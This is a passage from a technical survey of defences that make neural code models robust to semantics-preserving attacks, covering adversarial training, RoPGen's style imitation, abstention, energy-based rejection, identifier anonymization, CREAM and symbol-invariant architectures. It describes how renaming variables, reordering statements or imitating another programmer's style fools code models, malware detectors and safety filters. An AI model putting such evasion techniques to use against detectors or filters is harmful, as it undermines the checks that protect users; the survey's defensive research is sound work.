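The schedule accounts for most of the improvement. It added 4.7 points of clean F1 to ContraCode and 10.8 points under attack, while adversarial pre-training added about one point to each. These are also the largest gains in the paper. On Java summarization, the full method beat ordinarily trained ContraCode by 0.4 points on clean code and 5.8 under attack. On the Python task, when a transformer replaced the older recurrent network, the gains were 1.5 and 2.7 points.

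The staggered schedule updates the weights twice per batch, so part of the gain might come from more training. Jia and colleagues say the models had practically converged after ten rounds of training, which makes this less likely. A bigger concern is that the attack they used for testing picks at random which places in the code to change. Srikant's earlier work had found a search that succeeds about one and a half times as often on a normally trained model, so 40.7 is probably too high.

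Contrastive pre-training might help even without an adversary, but two studies conflict. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse on rewritten functions, but UniXcoder performed about as well as before. The researchers credit its contrastive pre-training. However, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that UniXcoder was easier to fool than the smaller CodeBERT when identifying who wrote a program. The benefit may depend on the task, or something else may have kept UniXcoder stable in the first study.

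### Copying other programmers' styles

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also addresses authorship attribution, the task of identifying the programmer who wrote a file. An attacker can hide by imitating someone else's style. *RoPGen* lists 23 style attributes that a tool can change automatically, including how programmers form names, where they declare variables and whether they write loops with `for` or `while`.

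RoPGen rewrites each training program in the style of every other author and keeps the true author as the label. It also makes copies with smaller style changes. The full network trains on the originals and the imitations, while three smaller networks train on the copies with smaller changes. These networks share the full network's weights and use the first 80% to 100% of the units in each layer. RoPGen makes its copies before training and doesn't search for the current model's worst case, so it is a form of data augmentation.

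RoPGen worked well against the attack it was built for. On C++ programs by 204 programming-contest participants, attackers who imitated another author fooled the attribution model DL-CAIS on 94.8% of the programs it had originally attributed correctly. RoPGen lowered this to 15.0%. Without the smaller networks, the figure was 15.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rewritten copies.

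Li, Chen and colleagues also tried min-max training, with an adversary that picked the single style change with the highest loss. The attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time. It can change many attributes at once, so the training adversary searched too small a set. Covering the right rewrites mattered far more here than finding the worst one in a narrow set. The test does favour RoPGen, because the attack uses the same imitation procedure that produced RoPGen's training copies.

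### What the methods cost

The computation figures in the table are estimates based on the published algorithms. A pass is one forward and one backward computation on a program, and ordinary training needs one pass per program in each round of training. The estimate for Srikant and colleagues assumes one gradient step for the places and one for the words in each round of their search. They recommend one to three search rounds.

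| Method | What it searches for during training | Passes per program |
|---|---|---|
| Srikant and colleagues | Places and words | About 12 to 34 |
| SPACE | Shifts of embeddings | 3 |
| Staggered training | Words in random places | About 3 |
| RoPGen | Nothing | One per copy, plus the smaller networks |

RoPGen avoids the search, but training takes longer because it adds imitations of each program. With 204 authors, a program can have 203 imitations. For PbNN, an attribution model based on code2vec, training time rose from 65.5 seconds to 5,876 seconds, about 90 times as long. Searching for adversarial examples can be slower still. Making one imitation took 1.5 seconds on average, while finding one adversarial example by repeatedly querying the model took 2,417 seconds, or about 40 minutes.

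*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared SPACE and RoPGen on CodeBERT. For defect detection, SPACE needed about 37 minutes of extra training and RoPGen about 39 hours. For clone detection, SPACE took just under three hours and RoPGen took 95 hours. RoPGen lowered attack success further on both tasks. Once trained, both models took about a hundredth of a second per program.

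Each extra pass takes more compute on a larger model, which makes ready-made rewrites attractive. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes augmenting training data with automatically disguised malicious code as the main emerging defence against attackers who use rewrites to get past safety filters. It calls for tools that make many varied rewrites and prove them correct. *SemRep* (2026) trains a code-editing model on semantics-preserving transformations and reports that the model is less affected by changes in comments, syntax and formatting.

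### Why clean accuracy can rise or fall

Jia and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for a theoretical argument that robustness always conflicts with accuracy. That work concerned image classifiers, but similar reasoning applies to code. Suppose a model can get at most 70 out of 100 programs right from their structure alone, and 90 if it also uses names. If an attacker can change every name, a robust model must give the same answer whatever the names are, so it can get at most 70 right, even on ordinary code.

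The size of this conflict depends on how much the names reveal. When Srikant and colleagues replaced variable and parameter names with placeholders during training, the seq2seq model's F1 for method naming fell by only 2.8 points, from 33.7 to 30.9, though the input still included other names, such as those of the functions being called.

The argument limits how well the best possible model can do, and real models usually do worse. With limited data, they learn accidental links between names and answers, which training on rewritten programs can break. This would explain why adversarial training raised clean F1 for Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and why the effect might fade with more data. Jia and colleagues trained on about 500,000 Java methods, more than three times as many as Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and lost 0.6 points of clean F1. The datasets and training recipes also differed, so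 this comparison is only suggestive.

Some losses in clean performance come from how the model is trained and aren't an unavoidable result of making it robust. On Python summarization, attacking every batch lowered the clean F1 of Jia and colleagues' pre-trained model from 36.6 to 33.0, while the staggered schedule raised it to 42.1. Attacking every batch also moved the weights much further from their pre-trained values (a distance of 323, compared with 233 for the staggered schedule and 208 for ordinary training), so the model had probably forgotten useful things from pre-training.

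The results also depend on the type of model. On the contest programs, RoPGen raised DL-CAIS's clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.1% but lowered PbNN's from 84.8% to 67.6%. Even so, the imitation attack's success rate against PbNN fell from 95% to 35%, so the share of programs PbNN got right under attack rose from roughly 4% to 44%.

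## What does letting the model abstain add?

When the names in a program are the only evidence for the answer, a model that must always answer has to rely on them, and an attacker can change them. A model that may abstain can limit its answers to cases where the rest of the code is enough. Bielik and Vechev applied this idea to type inference for JavaScript and TypeScript. They combined abstention with adversarial training and with a method that removes irrelevant parts of the program from the model's input. They also used a chain of models, each handling the cases on which the earlier ones abstained.

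In selective prediction, a model computes a confidence score for each input and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures such a model by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its selective risk (its error rate on those inputs). Raising the threshold usually lowers both. For example, *PYInfer* (2021), a type-inference model for Python, had a precision of 79.5% when it answered everything. With a threshold of 0.9, precision rose to 97.7%, but the model left 42% of the data unanswered.

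### Betting on a label

*PYInfer* applies its threshold to a model that never learned to abstain. Bielik and Vechev use a training method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, which adds "abstain" to the list of labels. Their type-inference model has nine ordinary labels: four basic types, four types for functions that return them, and one label for everything else. Abstaining is the tenth, and the ten probabilities add up to one. The loss is

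$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathbb{Y}|} y_i \log\left(p_i\, o_i + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{Y}$ is the set of ordinary labels, $y_i$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$, and $o_i$ is a payoff.

Liu and colleagues explain the formula as a bet on a horse race. The gambler spreads one unit of money over the horses and may keep some back. Money on the winner is multiplied by $o$, money on the losers is lost, and money kept back holds its value. A bet on a label that is correct with probability $q$ therefore makes money on average only if $q \cdot o$ is greater than 1. With a payoff of 9, a model should bet on any label more than 11% likely. This threshold rises to 50% with a payoff of 2 and 91% with a payoff of 1.1.

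At a payoff of exactly 1, the loss depends only on how much probability the model puts on wrong labels, so it is zero both for a model that is always right and for one that always abstains. Bielik and Vechev therefore start training with a payoff equal to the number of labels, where abstaining has no advantage, and gradually lower it to 1. By then the model has learned many correct answers, and replacing them with abstentions would not lower the loss. Without such a warm-up, training can fail. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a payoff below 6.3 from the start learned to abstain on everything.

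Bielik and Vechev's model answers if the total probability it assigns to labels other than "abstain" reaches a threshold. They choose the threshold after training to get the accuracy they want.

The special loss improves on a plain threshold, though not by much. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' network had an error rate of 6.12% when it answered everything and 0.66% when it answered only 80% of the examples. For an ordinary network with a threshold on its highest probability, the error rate fell from 6.79% to 1.05%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) points out that the payoff is the same for every example, so the loss doesn't explicitly steer abstention towards the harder ones.

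### Adversarial training on its own

Bielik and Vechev illustrate the problem with a short JavaScript function:

```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

Renaming `hex` to `color` makes the model wrongly predict that `color` is a number and get the type of `substring` wrong. The model still correctly predicts that `v` is a number, but with much less confidence.

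The first experiments used adversarial training without abstention on five networks. LSTM and DeepTyper read the syntax tree as a sequence, while GCN, GGNN and GNT read it as a graph. Each sample is a position in a program where the model must predict a type, and the test set has about 121,000 samples. In this table, robustness is the share of samples that the model gets right under every rewrite tried.

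| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robustness, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 44.9% | 87.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 52.4% | 87.1% | 55.1% |
| GCN | 82.6% | 49.1% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| GGNN | 86.7% | 52.1% | 86.1% | 57.9% |

Robustness rose by between 0.2 and 7 points, and every network lost some accuracy. The gain for GCN is far smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 3.1 points), so it may be due to chance. Bielik and Vechev blame the size of the input. These networks process a whole program, often hundreds of lines long, to predict the type of one expression, so a change anywhere can disturb every prediction.

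### Removing edges from the graph

To predict that `parseInt(...)` returns a number, a model needs only the function's name and perhaps the number of arguments. Bielik and Vechev try to find such relevant parts automatically and cut the rest out of the graph. They look for the smallest set of edges that leaves the model's loss about the same:

$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_{(x,y)} |\alpha(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(f(x), y) \approx \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(f(\alpha(x)), y)$$

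Here $\alpha$ is the rule that decides which edges to keep, and $|\alpha(x)|$ is the number of edges left in program $x$.

They first use gradients to estimate how much each node matters to a prediction. Then they treat the graph as a network of pipes. Each important node pumps out an amount of water proportional to its importance, and all of it must reach the node where the model makes its prediction. An integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number quantities and linear constraints, finds the smallest total pipe capacity that can carry the water. They can then remove the edges that carry no water. In all their experiments, a standard solver needed less than a second.

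The rule keeps or removes whole kinds of edges, such as all those that link a function call to its argument, rather than deciding on each edge separately. It therefore sometimes keeps an unnecessary edge of the same kind as a necessary one. But the rule depends only on the kind of edge and the kinds of syntax at its two ends, so renaming a variable can't change which edges are kept. If it depended on the whole program, an attacker could change the prediction by interfering with the edge removal.

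A model that must make a prediction for every input needs nearly all of its graph's edges to keep its loss from rising. If it can abstain on the hard cases, it can predict the rest from a much sparser graph. A rewrite then has no effect on a prediction if no path leads to it from the changed node. Where very few nodes remain, Bielik and Vechev suggest checking every possible renaming.

### A chain of models

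Training one model takes several rounds. The model first learns to answer or abstain on ordinary programs. The solver then removes edges from the programs' graphs, and the model trains on adversarial rewrites of the smaller graphs. These two steps repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.

A model trained to make no mistakes answers only 17% to 20% of the samples. Bielik and Vechev add its answers to the programs, remove the samples it answered from the training set and train another model on the rest. For example, once one model has predicted that `parseInt(...)` is a number, the next can learn that `v` has the same type as the expression assigned to it. They repeat this until a new model abstains on every remaining sample. This took seven models for GNT and eight for GGNN, and raised coverage to about 30%.

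A final model never abstains, so every sample gets an answer, and it can use the types that the earlier models filled in. With this addition, GGNN reached 87.7% accuracy and 67.0% robustness, compared with 86.7% and 52.1% after ordinary training. GNT's robustness also rose by 14.9 points, from 47.4% to 62.3%, but its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.6%.

So the method makes a model more robust even when the final system never abstains. Bielik and Vechev don't report results for abstention and edge removal separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The test also used a fairly weak attack that picked its changes at random instead of using gradients. In Yefet and colleagues' tests of code2vec, names chosen by gradient did far more damage than random ones, so a guided search might lower the 67.0% considerably.

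### How much of the 99.98% is useful?

At the strictest setting, without the last model, GNT scores 99.98% for robustness and GGNN 99.01%. These figures count abstaining as robust. A sample fails only if some rewrite produces a wrong answer, so a model that always abstains would score 100%. Bielik and Vechev acknowledge that such a model would be useless and also report results for the samples their models did answer.

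On unmodified code, GNT answered 29.3% of all samples correctly and abstained on 70.6%. Of the correct answers, 90% stayed correct under every rewrite tried. For the other 10%, at least one rewrite made the model abstain, but none produced a wrong answer. GNT was therefore correct on both the original code and every rewrite for about 26% of all samples (29.3% × 90%), compared with about 23% for GGNN (30.6% × 75.5%).

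| Model | Right under every rewrite | Wrong under at least one | Never wrong, but abstains at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, ordinary training | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% |
| GNT, full method, always answers | 62.3% | 37.7% | 0% |
| GNT, full method, strictest setting | 26.4% | 0.02% | 73.6% |
| GGNN, ordinary training | 52.1% | 47.9% | 0% |
| GGNN, full method, always answers | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0% |
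| GGNN, full method, strictest setting | 23.1% | 1.0% | 75.9% |

Even ordinarily trained GNT gets more samples right under every rewrite than the strict version does. But users can trust nearly every answer the strict version gives, while users of the version that always answers can't tell which 62% of its answers are safe.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a similar problem with image classifiers. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unmodified handwritten digits and scored 75.5% on a measure that didn't penalize rejecting altered ones. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, an alteration no more than a twentieth of the allowed size could make it reject the image. Chen and colleagues propose a full penalty for rejecting an unmodified input and a smaller one as the alteration grows. GNT's score falls from 99.98% if abstaining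 is never penalized to 29.3% if abstaining on the original program counts as a failure, and to 26.4% if any abstention does.

### Who answers instead?

Abstaining does little harm if something else can supply the answer, and in type inference a compiler or a programmer often can. The TypeScript compiler supplied the correct answers for Bielik and Vechev's dataset, using programmers' annotations, library specifications and all the files in each project. *Typilus* (2020), a type-inference system for Python, pairs its predictions with a type checker that can reject some of the wrong ones. If no tool can determine the type, the programmer just doesn't get a suggestion.

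*ATRO* (2020), a method for adversarial training with rejection, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of $c$, between 0 and ½, to an abstention. The same losses can be used to compare two versions of GNT. On unmodified code, the strict version abstains on 70.6% of samples, while the version that always answers is wrong on 13.4%. The strict version therefore has a lower average loss if the loss for a mistake is more than about five times the loss for an abstention. Under attack, it only needs to be about twice as large. An intermediate setting might be better than either, but Bielik and Vechev report only these two.

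Abstaining does more harm in a malware detector, because an attacker who can trigger it by rewriting code can either evade detection or overload the human analysts. Rewrites made GNT abstain on 10% of the samples it had answered correctly, and GGNN on about 24%.

Another option is to change the program and run the model again. CodeDenoise, from *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023), looks for inputs that a model has probably got wrong, finds the parts responsible and cleans them up, without retraining the model. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) proposes renaming variables or simplifying the code when a model's prediction seems uncertain. Both approaches use semantics-preserving changes, the same kind that attackers use to fool models.

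### Training time and other tasks

The models in a chain must be trained one after another because each depends on the outputs of the earlier ones. Bielik and Vechev estimate that ten models take ten times as long to train as one. Their networks were small enough for a single graphics card, but the same procedure would take far more computation with a modern language model. Structural changes to the code are also slower than renamings. Applying them once to the whole training set took seven seconds instead of 0.1, because the program had to convert the data back into code and parse it again.

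Bielik and Vechev leave open how well the method works beyond type inference, and there are reasons for doubt. A chain helps only if each program contains many things to predict, so that one answer can support the next, but a defect detector usually gives a single answer for a whole function. Types also tend to depend on a few nearby expressions, while a vulnerability may arise from lines far apart, which would leave fewer edges to remove. Finally, edge removal works only for graph networks, and most current code models take a sequence of tokens as input.

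### Rejecting unfamiliar code by its energy

A model can also abstain because a program looks unlike anything in its training data. The model's ordinary confidence is a poor way to detect such programs. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that models tend to stay confident even when their accuracy drops on new kinds of data, for instance after a library update or when another programmer takes over a project.

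*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) offers a different score, the energy. A classifier first computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each label and then turns these into probabilities. The energy is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. Probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the top label a probability of 88%, and so do 12 and 10. With $T = 1$, however, the energies are about −2.1 and −12.1. Low energy should indicate a familiar input.

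*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui and Yu, 2021) applied this score to code. Bui and Yu trained models on a main dataset and a collection of unrelated programs, with an extra loss term meant to separate the energies of the two groups. They then measured the percentage of familiar programs a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For TBCNN, a tree-based network that classifies C programs, the figure was 99.7% with ordinary confidence, 68.6% with energy alone and 0% after training with the extra loss term. But the unfamiliar programs in training and testing came from the same collection, so the model may have just learned to recognise that collection.

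For method naming, Bui and Yu used the energy threshold to discard 64% of the test methods. F1 on the rest rose from 39.86% to 74.38%, while discarding 64% at random gave 44.34%. The energy score therefore picks out hard cases, though the gain is probably overstated. Bui and Yu chose the threshold using test samples. They also attribute the starting score of 39.86% to a network called TreeCaps, but their results table lists that score for TBCNN and 47.01% for TreeCaps.

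The training also made predictions more stable under rewrites, even when the model didn't abstain. Renaming a variable changed 15.5% of TBCNN's predictions, down from 22.5%. The new names were random, so this measures average robustness. Bui and Yu did not test whether an attacker could find a name that produces both a wrong answer and a low energy.

### Confidence in larger models

Abstention works only if a model is usually less confident when it is wrong. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 measures of confidence and uncertainty on vulnerability detection and defect prediction. They used seven models, from CodeBERT to language models with seven billion parameters. Mistakes remained even among the most confident predictions, so raising the confidence threshold for answering eventually stopped helping.

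They also tried calibration, which adjusts confidence scores so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. This often made the scores more accurate but didn't consistently improve the choice of which predictions to accept. That makes sense, because common calibration methods rescale the scores but keep their order, so a model that answers the 80% of programs with the highest scores will answer the same programs before and after rescaling.

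A method that changes the order may do better. In preliminary experiments for *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) trained a small model to predict from a code model's raw scores whether the code model's answer was correct. On defect prediction, the method accepted 80% of the answers, and over 90% of those were correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang also propose sending the remaining cases to static analysers, which examine code without running it, but have not yet built that part.

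Finding a threshold that keeps working when the code changes is harder. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs were correct and tried to predict when the models' verdicts could be trusted. None of the predictors they tested transferred reliably from one set of programming problems to another. *X-LocVul* (2026) reports that in vulnerability detection, a threshold chosen in one period can become unusable later, even though the scores still carry some information.

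Models that write code can compare several attempts at the same task and abstain if the resulting programs behave differently. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports that an abstention rule based on uncertainty cut the rate of wrongly accepted programs to nearly zero. But if a model makes the same mistake in every attempt, its programs will agree. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares programs from different models, which catches more of these errors. Measuring how much the programs' behaviour differs also helps. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the best such measure had a correlation of −0.62 with correctness for GPT-3.5, compared with −0.24 for a measure that ignores distance.

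*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for its abstention rule. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks used to set the rule, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst rewrite of each task. The rule still worked when the researchers set it on one collection of Python problems and tested it on another.

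## Can a model be built so that names cannot change its answer?

Adversarial training and abstention make it harder to find a name that fools a model. A more direct defence is to hide the names from the model. Suppose a preprocessing step $C$ turns a program $x$ and every renamed version $x'$ into the same text, so that $C(x) = C(x')$. Any model $f$ that reads only this text must then give the same answer for every version, $f(C(x)) = f(C(x'))$. This defence doesn't require searching for names that fool the model.

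### Numbered placeholders

The usual way to do this is anonymization, which replaces identifiers with placeholders. In this Java method, the parameter and local variables get numbers in order of appearance:

```java
// Original
int spread(int[] prices) {
    int low = min(prices);
    int high = max(prices);
    return high - low;
}

// Anonymized
int spread(int[] VAR1) {
    int VAR2 = min(VAR1);
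    int VAR3 = max(VAR1);
    return VAR3 - VAR2;
}
```

If an attacker renames `prices` to `files` and `low` to `password`, the anonymized text stays the same. The preprocessing step therefore certifies that no renaming of these three variables can change the model's answer.

Other rewrites can still change the text. If the attacker swaps the two declarations, the method returns the same result, but its anonymized version becomes:

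```java
int spread(int[] VAR1) {
    int VAR2 = max(VAR1);
    int VAR3 = min(VAR1);
    return VAR2 - VAR3;
}
```

The last line is different even though the attacker didn't touch it. A dead declaration at the top would also raise the number of every variable declared after it.

Random placeholders break the link between a variable's number and its position. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2021) draws them from a list of 1,000 for each piece of code. An attacker can't influence the draw by renaming variables, but the model's answer may differ from one draw to the next. The model is therefore invariant to renaming only on average, although a vote over many draws would make its answer steadier.

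The preprocessing tool also has to determine which occurrences of a name belong to the same variable. If two separate loops each declare a variable `i`, a tool that only compares spellings gives both the same placeholder, so renaming one to `j` changes the anonymized text.

Finally, many names usually stay in the program, such as `spread`, `min` and `max` above. *Style, Not Self* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell which model wrote a program, uses a typical Python tool that renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and removes comments and type annotations. The tool keeps the names of top-level functions, classes, imports, built-ins and attributes, as well as the text of strings. Even this limited tool needed two corrections, because the first version missed some parameters and nested functions, and the second broke imports inside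 function bodies.

Anonymization is a simple form of canonicalization, which converts all equivalent programs of some class to one standard form. No tool can do this for all programs, because comparing the standard forms would then show whether any two programs behave the same, which no algorithm can decide in general.

### How much accuracy the names are worth

Chirkova and Troshin found in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020) that placeholders can also help a model handle rare names. Models with a fixed vocabulary often replace every name outside it with a single "unknown" marker. In `with open(myfnm) as myfp: data = myfnm.read()`, the second `myfnm` should be `myfp`, but a model can't detect the mistake if both names become the same marker. Chirkova and Troshin instead gave each rare identifier its own placeholder and kept the common names.

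They tested this on variable misuse, in which a model must find a wrongly used variable and choose the right one. With a vocabulary of 1,000 names, a transformer found and repaired 86.8% of the bugs in Python functions, compared with 72.4% when the rare names shared a marker. With 50,000 names, the figures were 87.0% and 81.4%. The method doesn't make the model robust, because an attacker can still rename a variable to a common word.

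The 2021 study hid all the names. Completion scores in the table are mean reciprocal ranks, which would be 100 if the correct answer were always the model's first guess and 50 if it were always the second.

| Task | Language | With names | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse (% repaired) | Python | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Variable misuse (% repaired) | JavaScript | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Function naming (F1) | Python | 35.7 | 25.3 |
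| Function naming (F1) | JavaScript | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Code completion | Python | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Code completion | JavaScript | 64.2 | 60.8 |

Hiding the names does not seem to hurt performance on variable misuse, and it even helps with Python completion. But the model with names was at a disadvantage, because about a quarter of the values in the code were replaced by the "unknown" marker. The 2020 paper allows a fairer comparison, because its best models kept common names and used placeholders for rare ones. Compared with those models, hiding everything lowered variable misuse scores by 5.8 points in Python and 4.3 in JavaScript, and completion scores by 6.6 and 9.3 points. Some of this drop came from also hiding constants and built-in names.

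Performance dropped most on function naming. In one example, a Python function that counts words had a real name meaning "get dictionary". The model with names predicted `get dict`, and the model without them predicted `get all`. A better model might recover part of the loss by working out what the code does. Chirkova and Troshin found that the model without names made little use of the program's structure, since removing the structure from its input lowered F1 only from 25.3 to 23.3.

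The drop in performance also depends on which names the tool hides. Srikant and colleagues' model, which still received the names of called functions, lost only 2.8 points. The two studies used different models and data, but the gap between their results suggests that called functions provide much of the evidence. An attacker can't simply rename those functions when they belong to a standard library.

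### Subtracting what the names alone suggest

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents CREAM, a method that keeps the names but tries to remove their misleading effect. In one example, a model correctly named a function `sort`, but predicted `open` after the variable `arr` was renamed `f`. In Java, `f` often stands for a file, so it appears in many functions named `open`.

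Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a name can affect a model's answer. The model can link the name directly to an answer that often occurs with it, or it can use the name to interpret the rest of the code. They try to remove the direct effect and keep the other.

To do this, they run the same network on three inputs: the code without identifiers, the whole program, and the identifiers alone. These give the scores $Z_f$, $Z_k$ and $Z_t$ for each possible answer. For most of the training, the network learns from the average of the three, with extra loss terms for the code without identifiers and for the identifiers alone. When it makes a prediction, CREAM uses

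$$Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1 - \alpha) Z_t$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the names' direct effect to remove. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Score | `sort` | `open` |
|---|---|---|
| Code without names, $Z_f$ | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Whole program, $Z_k$ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Names alone, $Z_t$ | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Total with $\alpha = 0$ | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Total with $\alpha = 0.8$ | 3.0 | 2.6 |

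To test robustness, Gao and colleagues replaced identifiers with random ones from the same dataset. These are the results for CodeBERT:

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, CREAM | Renamed, ordinary | Renamed, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming (F1, six languages) | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Defect detection (accuracy) | 63.5% | 64.1% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| Classifying programs by purpose (accuracy) | 98.0% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 97.6% |

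CREAM recovers most of the performance that defect detection loses to renaming, without lowering clean accuracy. In function naming, renaming still lowers F1 by more than 14 points.

The subtraction contributes less of the gain than the three-input training does. For function naming in PHP, the training alone raised CodeBERT's score on renamed code from 23.4 to 31.3, and adding the subtraction raised it to 35.8. Increasing $\alpha$ always improved performance on renamed code, but performance on clean code peaked at an $\alpha$ of around 0.6 and then fell. Gao and colleagues therefore chose values between 0.4 and 0.8.

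CREAM does not guarantee that its answer stays the same when names change, because the network still takes the names as input when it processes the whole program. Its tests use random names, so they measure only average robustness.

Simple placeholders may even work better when robustness matters most. On Python function naming, CodeBERT with CREAM scored 37.7 F1 on the original names and 7.3 on random ones. Gao and colleagues also report that replacing all identifiers with placeholders lowers F1 on Python by 30%. If that figure is relative, like most in the paper, each of their three models would still score above 15, whatever names the attacker chose.

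### One stream per symbol

Some networks can tell variables apart without giving them names or numbers. *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017) turns logical formulas into graphs in which every variable has the label `VAR`. Each variable has a single node, linked to the places where it occurs and to the "for all" or "there exists" that introduces it. Renaming the variables therefore doesn't change the graph. At picking statements that help to prove a theorem, the network reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the best earlier model.

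A transformer reads a sequence rather than a graph, so it needs a different solution. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, process the input once for each interchangeable symbol, such as a local variable. They call each of these parallel computations a stream. For the expression `high - low`, the two streams receive:

| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| For `high` | THIS − OTHER |
| For `low` | OTHER − THIS |

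All streams use the same weights. The network also averages the streams into a combined view, but at each symbol's position it uses the values from that symbol's own stream. The streams can read this view, which helps the network relate symbols to one another. In the output, each symbol's score comes from its own stream, and each ordinary word's score is averaged over all streams.

Işık and Li prove that for any renaming $r$ that permutes the interchangeable symbols and leaves everything else alone, the model $M$ satisfies

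$$M(r(x)) = r(M(x))$$

Renaming the input thus has the same effect as renaming the output. If the output contains no interchangeable symbols, as with a "vulnerable" or "safe" label, renaming the input doesn't change it.

The proof uses the fact that renaming only changes the order of the streams. If `high` and `low` swap names, their streams swap places, but each still contains the same input. Since all streams share their weights, each one produces the same values as before, and the average stays the same because it doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

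Işık and Li tested the model on logic problems, not on code. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. They trained models on data in which the variables in the answers always first appeared in the same order, then tested them on ordinary formulas. A standard transformer solved only 41.6%, compared with 95.6% after training on the original data. The symbol-invariant model solved 98.0%. A model trained on code with numbered placeholders carries the same risk, so developers must also number the code it reads later.

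An earlier method, which gives each symbol a partly random vector, solved 93.3% of the formulas. Its consistency score, which is 100% when every renaming of a formula leads to the same answer, was 93.0% for formulas with five variables. The symbol-invariant model scored 100%, as the theorem requires.

A model can be correct without being consistent, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the formulas but scored only 1% for consistency with five variables. A formula can have many solutions, and GPT-5.2 gave a different one for almost every renaming.

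This design is hard to use for code mainly because it requires so much computation. Attention takes time proportional to $S L^2$ for $S$ symbols and a sequence of length $L$, compared with $L^2$ in an ordinary transformer. With ten symbols, a prediction took about five milliseconds, but Işık and Li consider the computation prohibitive for programs with hundreds of local variables. The model also can't invent a new variable name, because it creates streams only for symbols in the input. This currently rules out most code generation.

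An existing transformer can be converted, with some loss of accuracy. After five rounds of further training, a converted model solved 90.6% of the formulas, compared with 95.6% for the original.

### Making statement order irrelevant

*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SymC, which offers a guarantee for reordered statements. SymC uses the program dependence graph, which has an arrow from one statement to another if the second uses a value the first computes, or if the first controls whether the second runs. In the `spread` method, the declarations of `low` and `high` both depend on `prices`, and the return statement depends on both declarations. Swapping the two declarations leaves these arrows unchanged.

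An ordinary transformer also receives the position of each token in the text. SymC instead uses distances in the dependence graph. Leaving out a scaling factor, its attention weights are

$$\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top + D)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the usual query and key vectors and $D$ holds the graph distances. If two statements swap places without changing the graph, their vectors swap places too but keep the same values. The model then averages the vectors or takes the largest value in each dimension, and neither operation depends on their order.

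The guarantee covers only reorderings that map the graph onto itself, not renaming or added statements. SymC also misses some harmless reorderings because its analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent.

Pei and colleagues compared SymC with other models on code with reordered statements:

| Model | Naming F1, before | Naming F1, after | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
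| SymC (68 million parameters) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder (3 billion) | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |

The other models often changed their predictions, but their scores hardly moved, so reordering must have corrected about as many predictions as it made wrong. The guarantee therefore makes SymC more predictable, but SymC already had most of its F1 lead before the reordering. The same was true for defect prediction, where SymC scored 68.8 and the best alternative, UniXcoder, scored 67.1 both before and after reordering, even though 2.9% of its answers changed.

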